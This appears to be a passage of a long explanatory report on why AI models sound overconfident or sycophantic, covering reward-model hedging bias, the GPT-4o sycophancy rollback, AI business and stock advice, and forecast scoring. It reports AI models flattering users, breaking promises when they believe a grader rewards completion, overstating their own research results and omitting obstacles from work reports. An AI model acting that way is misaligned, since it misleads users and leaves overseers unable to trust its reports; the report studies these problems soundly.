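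The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in the models' ordinary ones, although the researchers' own check found fewer in the cautious answers. Assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality (0.68), but this is weaker evidence because good answers may seem more assertive.

Hosking and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of error lowered an answer's overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. A model trained on such ratings could learn to favor a wrong answer over no answer.

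*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined four public datasets of choices that developers had used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of strong certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% versus 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

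Raters therefore seem to dislike hedging without particularly liking boasts. The difference is small, and some hedged texts may have lost because they were worse in other ways. But readers treat a plain statement as a confident one. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people decided whether to rely on an AI's answers about capital cities. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when it expressed certainty, and about as often when it used a plain phrase such as "The answer is". So a model that learns only to drop "I think" will sound sure to most people.

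The hedges in this research were mostly phrases such as "I'm not sure". Gaertig and Simmons found that people dislike such phrases from human advisers too, but are happy with ranges and probabilities. Raters might also accept an answer of "between 0 and 20 points", though neither of these studies tested that.

### What reward models learn from them

A reward model can turn a slight preference into a strong one. Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model on opening phrases for answers about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. Real raters' preference was much weaker. Part of the gap may come from testing the openings without answers after them.

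Leng and colleagues made two copies of the same complete answer and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 in one and from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether or not the answer was good. Datasets of raters' choices rarely contain such confidence scores, so the models' general tendency to penalize expressed doubt probably carried over to a format that was new to them.

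The problem persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top-ranked model on a leading benchmark. It compared the scores for direct answers with the scores for the same answers after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When an answer is wrong, the hedged version should score higher, but all five models generally gave higher scores to the direct version. Across four sets of questions, the only exception was one model on one set.

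In the next test, each reward model chose between a right answer and a direct wrong one. Adding a hedge to the right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The top model on the benchmark chose the hedged right answer only about 46% of the time.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Accuracy lost after correction | Agreement with a user's wrong answer |
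|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 9.4 points | −3.6 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 points | 31% |

The older model's small drop in accuracy doesn't show that it handles hedges well, because its accuracy was close to chance even without them. The last column covers only questions that the reward model got right when the user offered no opinion.

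Fein and colleagues also devised a correction. They compared a reward model's internal activity as it processed hedged and direct versions of the same answers, and averaged the differences to find the pattern that represented hedging. They then removed that pattern before the model calculated its score. This nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models also tended to score direct answers higher on questions they had originally got right, and hedged answers higher on questions they had got wrong.

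This method didn't work for agreement with the user, because it couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. The researchers also didn't use the corrected scores to train a language model, so they can't say how much better its answers would be.

### What happens to the trained model

The most direct test compares the same model before and after RLHF. Leng and colleagues did this with several small public models, asking for a confidence score after each answer. The scores varied widely before RLHF and clustered at the high end afterwards. When the researchers ran standard RLHF themselves on two models, accuracy generally improved across six sets of questions, but calibration got worse.

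Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models. Base models used more hedges than expressions of certainty, and models trained with RLHF did the reverse. When they asked nine models from 2023 to indicate how sure they were, 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong. That error rate is out of date because current models are much more accurate, but the comparison between base and RLHF models is still useful evidence about the training method.

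RLHF can also make wrong answers harder for people to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. RLHF made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be right. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems.

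*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), by Katherine Tian and colleagues, suggests that a model can sound too sure by default and still give a more useful estimate of its confidence when asked. Tian's team tested models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 after RLHF. The confidence scores the models gave in words or numbers were usually better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, often with about half the calibration error. The study compared two measures of confidence in models that were already trained, so it doesn't contradict the comparisons of models before and after RLHF.

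### Do users reward agreement?

A model can also win approval through sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In the classic study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants and showed that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose. Training against a reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy. But the model was already sycophantic before that training began, so RLHF can't have been the only cause.

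Users seem to like sycophantic answers about their personal lives. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Across the experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9–15% higher and were 13% more willing to use the model again. They also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship.

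The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. People may therefore have disliked the criticism more than they liked the flattery. Either way, a model trained on these ratings would learn to stop criticising.

Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring conclusion from an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. The AI model was sycophantic, offering more arguments for whatever the participant already favoured. Even so, its advice moved people away from their initial leanings on average, because the information in it influenced them more than the sycophancy did. Participants didn't prefer a more sycophantic version.

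The difference may come from the subject. People who have just described a quarrel want to hear that they behaved well, while someone making an economic decision may mostly want to get it right. Business advice is closer to the economic case, though a director who has already announced a coaching programme may have as much pride at stake as someone in a quarrel. Schwardmann also found that making the model more sycophantic weakened the helpful effect.

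### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT, because it had made the model's answers too agreeable. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and to how the model used recent data, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. The company released the update because of the positive response from users.

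OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

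In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it said that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if users liked the model.

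This is good evidence that user approval can mislead a company, since users' response was one reason it launched a faulty product. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up reward caused the fault. As with Taylor's labourers, several things changed at once, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of versions trained with and without each change. It also called its explanation an early assessment.

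Memory may also have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) later tested several models using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. User profiles stored in a model's memory had the largest effect, raising one model's tendency to agree by 45%. The sample was small, and the effect varied between models.

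The episode is much more direct evidence of flattery than of overclaiming. The faulty version mainly approved of whatever users felt or wanted, and OpenAI didn't report that it had become more confident about facts. But flattery can lead an adviser to overclaim. If a director is certain that coaching works, a model trained to win approval can get hers just by agreeing, as in Prendergast's theory of yes men.

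### What else makes models overconfident?

RLHF rewards truth when raters can recognise it. Crowdworkers in Hosking's study marked answers down for factual errors, though not by enough, and RLHF generally raised accuracy in Leng's experiments. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) therefore overstates its case when it argues that truth "carries no gradient" in RLHF and that confident fabrication is a structural consequence of rewarding user satisfaction. The argument works better for claims that raters can't check, which include most causal advice.

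Tests can also encourage models to guess, even when no human rates the answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests of AI models give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right on each of 30 hard questions would score six points on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know" every time. Developers want their models to do well on these tests, so they have a reason to produce models that guess.

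Kalai and colleagues also argue that some false statements arise before this stage, because a model that learns from text can't always distinguish true statements from plausible false ones. Their argument explains why a model answers when it should decline, but not why the reward models in Leng's and Fein's tests penalised a hedge when the answer stayed the same.

A model might also sound confident because it imitates confident writing. The phrase "I'm not sure" rarely appears in textbooks, encyclopaedias or business bestsellers, and the example answers that developers use for training may have the same style. But if imitation of ordinary text were the main cause, base models should sound at least as sure as finished models, and Zhou's team found that they sound less sure. In the older GPT-3 family, the version trained on example answers also favoured hedges, and the pattern changed only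 in the version trained with RLHF. This is decent evidence against imitation for those models. Newer models often learn from answers that other AI models wrote, so they could inherit confidence that originally came from RLHF.

Developers now also train models heavily on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. This should make models more accurate, but it doesn't necessarily make them honest about uncertainty. If the program gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, a model that is 60% sure scores the same on average whether it says "certainly" or "probably", so this training neither rewards nor discourages an overconfident tone. It also can't cover most causal questions, because nobody knows, for example, what a company's sales would have been without coaching.

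Automatic grading could also teach the model to aim for whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run. They trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing the job.

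A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The two copies of each version differed only in what their documents said about the grader, so the gap is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affected their behaviour. These versions had received no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues designed the task to force a conflict, so the 87% figure is a poor guide to how often a released model would act this way.

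That training used an automatic grader, so the study isn't evidence about human approval. But it suggests that replacing human raters with software won't fix the problem if the software also misses overclaims.

Comparisons of models before and after RLHF are the best evidence that it adds overconfidence of its own. They mostly cover small public models or models from 2023, and none shows how much of the overconfidence comes from each cause.

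### How far do companies still rely on ratings?

OpenAI said in May 2025 that it trained its models with several rewards, including ones for correctness, safety, following the company's written rules and users' approval. It also used users' ratings to decide whether to launch an update. It didn't say how much weight each reward carried, so outsiders can't tell how strongly ratings affect the finished model.

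After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people tire of after a few days, but it's a much less reliable check on causal advice. Men from the Cambridge-Somerville programme were still grateful decades later for help that had no measurable benefit.

Companies also write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it to train them. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid lying, acknowledge uncertainty, express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and avoid flattery. OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026).

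Such rules can help, because a developer can tell human or automatic graders to reward answers that follow them. But the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI launched the faulty GPT-4o update. Graders also need to be able to tell whether an answer follows the rule. They can easily see whether an answer about coaching includes a range, but they have to know how strong the evidence is to judge whether the range is wide enough.

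## How do AI systems perform as business and policy advisers?

AI models can beat experienced managers at some business predictions. Acting on their advice has helped less reliably, and some models overstate research findings, including their own. Most published studies tested models released between 2023 and 2025, so these studies are better evidence of how AI advisers can go wrong than of how often the newest ones do.

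### Picking which ventures will raise money

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models and people to predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money, so the results could not have been in that data. Each model made 870 comparisons, covering every pair of projects in both orders. The researchers gave the same information to 346 managers recruited online and three investors with MBA training.

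Each ranking's score was its correlation with the final ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The human forecasters scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Several models scored above 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. It put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human forecaster.

With only 30 projects, a score of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9, and the best of many models probably scored that high partly by luck. But luck is a less convincing explanation for several models beating every human benchmark.

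The contest tested prediction, which is easier than causal advice. A model could pick winners partly by whether they had a professional video, even if the videos had no effect, but a founder deciding whether to pay for one needs to know what it would change.

Using an AI that forecasts well also doesn't automatically make people better forecasters. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* describes an experiment in which 348 people judged start-ups. Using a language model changed how they thought about the problem but did not significantly improve their predictions.

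### Asking ChatGPT about Nvidia

In another experiment, advice from ChatGPT seems to have made forecasts worse. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, showed nearly 300 managers and executives a recent price chart for the chip company Nvidia and had each privately forecast its share price a month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to discuss the share in a small group or consult ChatGPT alone, and everyone made a second forecast.

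*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that executives who used ChatGPT raised their stock forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those in discussion groups lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts turned out to be less accurate than their first, while the discussion groups' second forecasts were more accurate.

The accuracy result is weak evidence, because everyone forecast only Nvidia's share price over one month. If the price had soared that month, the ChatGPT users would probably have done better. The increase in optimism is stronger evidence, since it doesn't depend on how the price moved afterward. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence. That is a rough measure, because some people may have copied a precise number from the screen. The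 version of ChatGPT used in the study also had no live market data.

Other research suggests that the optimism wasn't limited to Nvidia. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that language models' forecasts extended recent trends, although returns on individual shares tend to reverse. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, and their confidence intervals were too narrow. According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), the models made these mistakes even though they could explain the biases, and better prompts helped only modestly. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, found recurring reasoning errors in stock recommendations from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity.

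These results are compatible with those of the Kickstarter contest. A project's page describes its product and team, and a model can use that information to make a forecast. Past prices help very little in predicting next month's price, so a good adviser would mostly explain how uncertain any forecast was.

### The same fashionable strategy for every company

Strategy questions are harder to score, because often nobody knows the right answer. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) gave models seven strategic dilemmas and made them choose between two options in each. The models usually chose to offer something distinctive rather than compete as a commodity, to use technology to assist workers rather than replace them, and to favor the long term over the short term.

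The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in about 15,000 simulations (Rogelberg, 2026, *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*). The models' preferences often stayed the same when the researchers reworded the prompts or asked for pros and cons. Describing the company in detail reduced these preferences only modestly, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*. In a summary of the work, Levina compares the models to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant" who repeats what is popular.

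Near-uniform answers don't by themselves show that the advice was bad. Suppose that being distinctive is the right strategy for 70% of companies. An adviser that knows almost nothing about its client should recommend it every time, and will be right 70% of the time. An adviser that recommended it to a random 70% of companies would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The first adviser should also say that it needs more information.

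More worryingly, details about the company made little difference to the models' advice, although judging this requires knowing how much those details should have mattered. The wording may also have influenced the models, since few companies would call their own strategy "commoditization", and some that reject the word do very well by selling cheaply.

A small pilot study, *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, found a much larger effect of context in 240 runs with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four of the dilemmas. A specific company description completely reversed GPT-4o's recommendation and raised its share of direct answers from 72% to 98%. This is weak evidence because there were only about ten runs for each combination of model, dilemma and prompt, but it suggests that the models may abandon their fashionable preferences when a description clearly enough favors the other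 option.

A better test would use decisions whose results researchers could later observe. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, 2026) argues that AI can do strategy if people make strategy verifiable in this way. The test should also include human consultants, who may favor the same ideas if they have read the same bestselling books.

### Is the training text to blame?

Romasanta and colleagues attribute the models' preferences to their training text, in which words such as "augmentation" have positive connotations. *Mean Articulation Machines* similarly argues that language models tend to reproduce whatever is frequent in their training data. But the models in the strategy study had also received later training, including RLHF, which could have caused or strengthened these preferences.

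To separate the two causes, researchers need to compare a model before and after that later training. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) makes this comparison with different choices. Park wrote 20 business scenarios, each with one option that fitted values AI developers train for, such as safety and honesty, and another that favoured profit or efficiency. In one, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and must either halt production or continue while monitoring the contamination. Park asked each question 50 times, then repeated it with added pressure, such as a warning that the company was close to bankruptcy.

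| Model | Scenarios where it mostly chose the developer-favoured option | How often pressure reversed that choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before later training | 10 of 20 | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after later training | 19 of 20 | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 2% |

The untrained Llama's even split could mean that it had no overall preference or that such a small model was answering almost at random. A second test makes the random explanation less likely. When Park asked the models to rank five groups with a stake in a company's decisions, the untrained Llama put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. After the later training, it put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42% of the time.

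So later training can make a model give nearly the same kind of advice in every situation. This isn't always a fault. A company with rising contamination in its food should perhaps halt production even when money is short, and Claude Haiku 4.5's developer may have intended the model's advice to stay the same in such cases. But a client who sees only the recommendation can't tell how much of it comes from the facts of the case.

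Park's results don't establish why models recommend fashionable strategies. Developers have clear reasons to train a model to prefer safety, but no obvious reason to train it to prefer distinctive products, so the training text remains a plausible source. Raters may also have rewarded fashionable advice because they agreed with it. Running the seven dilemmas on models before and after RLHF would help show which explanation is right. Llama's later training also combined several methods, so Park's results can't be attributed to RLHF alone.

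The tone of AI advice may have a different source from its content. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) studied eight small models trained only on text. Six gave lower probabilities to the wording of invented historical events than to that of real ones, but none of the eight expressed doubt in a way that reflected this difference. A model trained on Classical Chinese hedged more on familiar questions (8.3% of answers) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). It had apparently picked up a courtly formula, "this foolish minister does not know", that often comes before a detailed and confident answer.

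The largest of these models was very small by current standards, and the Chinese comparison comes from a single training run. Still, the study helps interpret the finding that models hedge more before RLHF than after it. Some of the hedges that RLHF removes may have carried little information about the model's knowledge.

### Vague questions and mistaken bosses

Managers often ask for advice without saying exactly what they want. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) wrote 30 business scenarios, each with three ambiguities, such as an undefined goal of "broad market adoption". Gemini 2.5 Pro gave advice on each original scenario and on versions that human experts had partly or fully clarified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored the advice from 1 to 5.

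Clarifying the question raised the score for respecting the client's constraints from 3.15 to 4.53. Part of this increase was automatic, because a model can't follow a limit it hasn't been given. Scores for how easy the advice would be to carry out did not detectably change, so advice based on guesswork looked as ready to use as advice based on clear instructions.

In one scenario, a company had to decide how to launch an AI companion before a safety summit whose outcome was unknown. Gemini recommended limits to protect users, partly because they would fit the summit's "likely outcomes". When the experts specified that strict rules were coming, it made the same recommendation. The recommendation may have been right both times, but the first time, Gemini used a guess about the summit as one of its reasons.

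The researchers also asked 16 practising managers to rate ten of the answers, mainly to check Claude's scores. The managers gave an average rating of 4.58 out of 5, compared with Claude's 3.53, and hardly agreed with each other about which answers were better (the average correlation between two managers was 0.16). A developer who trained a model on individual ratings like these would learn little about which advice was sound.

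A separate test gave four models instructions with a deliberate flaw.

| Flawed instruction | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek 3.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count 100 users in a month as broad adoption of a global product | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Challenged |
| Move half of all bottle customers to tubes without losing any bottle sales | Challenged weakly | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |
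| Invent the cause of an incident to meet a deadline | Challenged | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |

The table has only one scenario for each type of flaw, so it isn't a reliable ranking of the models. The second instruction isn't strictly impossible, because new customers could replace the lost bottle sales. GPT-5.1 pointed out the problem and tried to redefine the goals, which a real manager might find more useful than a refusal. The clearest failure came in the third case, where DeepSeek went along with the deception and proposed firing an entire night shift. Human consultants can be yes men too, and the study didn't test whether they would have objected more often.

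### AI advice for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in Kenya that tested whether businesses did better with an AI adviser. The researchers randomly gave 640 entrepreneurs either a GPT-4-powered business mentor on WhatsApp or a standard business guide, and followed them for five months.

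The researchers found no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in Management Science, reports that the effect differed between stronger and weaker businesses. Entrepreneurs who were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of the mentor, while those who were doing well may have gained more than 15%. If the two groups were equal in size, the average effect would be a gain of only about 2.5%.

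Regression to the mean can't explain the result, because each group had its own controls. The evidence is stronger for the gap between the groups than for the gain among the strong performers, which the researchers describe more cautiously.

The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the difference seems to have come from which suggestions they followed. Suppose the mentor tells shop owners to cut prices, advertise more and keep better accounts. An owner who understands her costs may see that a price cut would ruin her, while a struggling one may try it first because it is easy. Someone who read only the mentor's answers could not predict this harm.

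Human consulting seems to have helped most where management was weakest, the opposite of the pattern for GPT-4's advice. This may be because a consultant who visits every week can notice when a client is about to act on the wrong suggestion, but the trials of human and AI advice differ in too many ways to show that this is the reason. Newer models may give better advice than GPT-4, which was released in 2023, but better advice alone might not help an owner who chooses badly among the suggestions.

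### Overstated findings and invented sources

Advisers also use AI models to summarise research, which can add certainty that the original lacked. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models produced summaries with broader claims than the originals, even when prompted to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26–73% of cases.

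A typical overstatement turns "patients in this trial improved" into "the treatment improves patients' health", which may not be true of patients outside the trial. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to make such broad claims. The study was mostly about how widely a finding applies, so it is less direct evidence about whether models turn correlations into causal claims.

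Newer models have overstated the results of their own research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, but their write-ups made the results sound better than they were. Epoch AI could catch this because it could measure the gain itself, whereas a company that asks for a strategy usually can't measure the strategy's effect.

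A model can also mislead by leaving something out. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. If a model estimated the effect of coaching without half of the sales records and didn't say so, the client would trust the estimate too much, even if every sentence in the report was true. OpenAI says that extra instructions in its coding tool substantially reduce these omissions.

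Consultants who use AI are supposed to catch such errors, but they don't always do so. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report on automated penalties in the welfare system, which it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic work that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, as the Associated Press reported that October. Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee and disclosed in a corrected version that it had used an OpenAI model.

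The government department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. The invented sources show that nobody had properly checked the evidence for the recommendations, though they don't prove that the recommendations were wrong.

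## What makes advisers state their uncertainty accurately?

Advisers tend to state their uncertainty more accurately when someone compares their forecasts with what happened and scores them in a way that penalises exaggeration. This is easy for weather forecasts but much harder for causal advice, because nobody observes what would have happened if the client had acted differently. The closest substitute is to have advisers forecast trial results before anyone knows them, which both human experts and AI models have now done many times.

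### A score that rewards honesty

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts in 1950. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference between that number and the stated probability.

Suppose the retail chain is testing coaching in a trial, and a consultant thinks there is a 60% chance that the trial will show a gain of at least 5 points. If her estimate is correct, her average penalty depends on what she tells the client.

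| Stated chance | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

If the true chance of an event is *p* and an adviser says *q*, her average penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first part depends on how unpredictable the event is, and she can't change it. The second part is zero only if she states the true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Many reasonable-looking scores lack it. If the penalty were the gap between her forecast and the outcome, instead of the square of that gap, she would do best to say 100% whenever the true chance was above 50%.

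Rating advisers before the outcome is known encourages them to overstate their confidence. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, people who got no feedback on advisers' accuracy found confident advisers more credible, so a consultant who wanted a high rating would claim to be at least 90% sure.

Honest consultants are likely to score better only over multiple forecasts, though. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a consultant who says 90% has a 60% chance of outscoring one who honestly says 60%. After ten similar, independent forecasts, the honest consultant has an 83% chance of being ahead.

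A proper score also guarantees honesty only if nothing else depends on the forecast. In the earlier fee example, overclaiming raised the chance of winning a contract worth 100 from 40% to 60%. Suppose the honest adviser says 60%, the overclaiming adviser says 90%, and the only cost to either is that the client deducts a fixed sum multiplied by the Brier penalty from the fee. That sum would have to be about 196, nearly twice the value of the contract, before honesty paid better. Showing clients each consultant's past scores before they choose one would probably work better.

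### Weather, politics and forecasting bots

Forecasters at the US Weather Service have given the public a percentage chance of rain since the 1960s. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that these percentages closely matched how often it rained. Weather forecasters answer the same kind of question every day and see the result the next day, and few other advisers have such good conditions for learning.

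Forecasters who get quick feedback may still exaggerate if they have a reason to. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reported that when the Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Viewers mind unexpected rain more than carrying an umbrella they don't need, so the channel had a reason to overstate small chances.

Political forecasting is harder, but practice and training seem to help. From 2011 to 2015, Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether a leader would lose power by a certain date, and the project ranked the volunteers by Brier score. It also randomly assigned some of them to a training course, which taught, among other things, to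 start from how often similar events had happened before. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training improved scores by 6–11% in each of the four years.

Because the training was randomly assigned, this is good evidence that it worked. It is weaker evidence about the effect of scoring, because the project scored everyone and had no unscored group for comparison. The project also put roughly the most accurate 2% of its forecasters into teams of "superforecasters", who continued to do well in later years, which would be unlikely if they had only been lucky.

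AI models have recently caught up with skilled human forecasters in such contests. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026, and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. The close result applies only to the best systems, since a team of all 274 bots did about 12 points worse than the professionals. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

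Other contests had similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In August, a bot led the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, and AI agents held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). In September, AI systems finished in the top two places (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026).

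These results show that AI systems can give accurate probabilities when someone scores them against outcomes. But the tests, like the Kickstarter contest, covered prediction and not causal advice. A bot can forecast how many cars a company will deliver next quarter without being able to estimate how many more it would deliver if it cut its prices.

### Forecasting a trial before anyone knows the result

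An adviser who predicts the result of a randomised trial makes a causal claim that others can score against the result. The Belgian consulting study asked consultants and academics, on a small scale, to forecast its findings.

In 2019 the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt launched a website to collect such forecasts routinely. They wanted a record of what people expected beforehand, because almost any result can seem obvious once people have seen it. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects posted on the site from 2020 to 2024, which attracted 53,298 forecasts. They had results for 66 of the projects.

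On average, forecasters overestimated treatment effects, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which treatments would have larger effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, while expertise in the particular field made no difference. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. A client would therefore usually have done better to average several people's forecasts, and reduce the result to allow for their optimism, than to hire the most confident forecaster.

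In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave AI models the same task. She collected economics papers that first appeared in 2026, nearly all of them reporting randomised experiments, and found the plans the researchers had registered beforehand. Six models read the plans and forecast the results without internet access. Each model forecast results only for papers released after its reported knowledge cut-off. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

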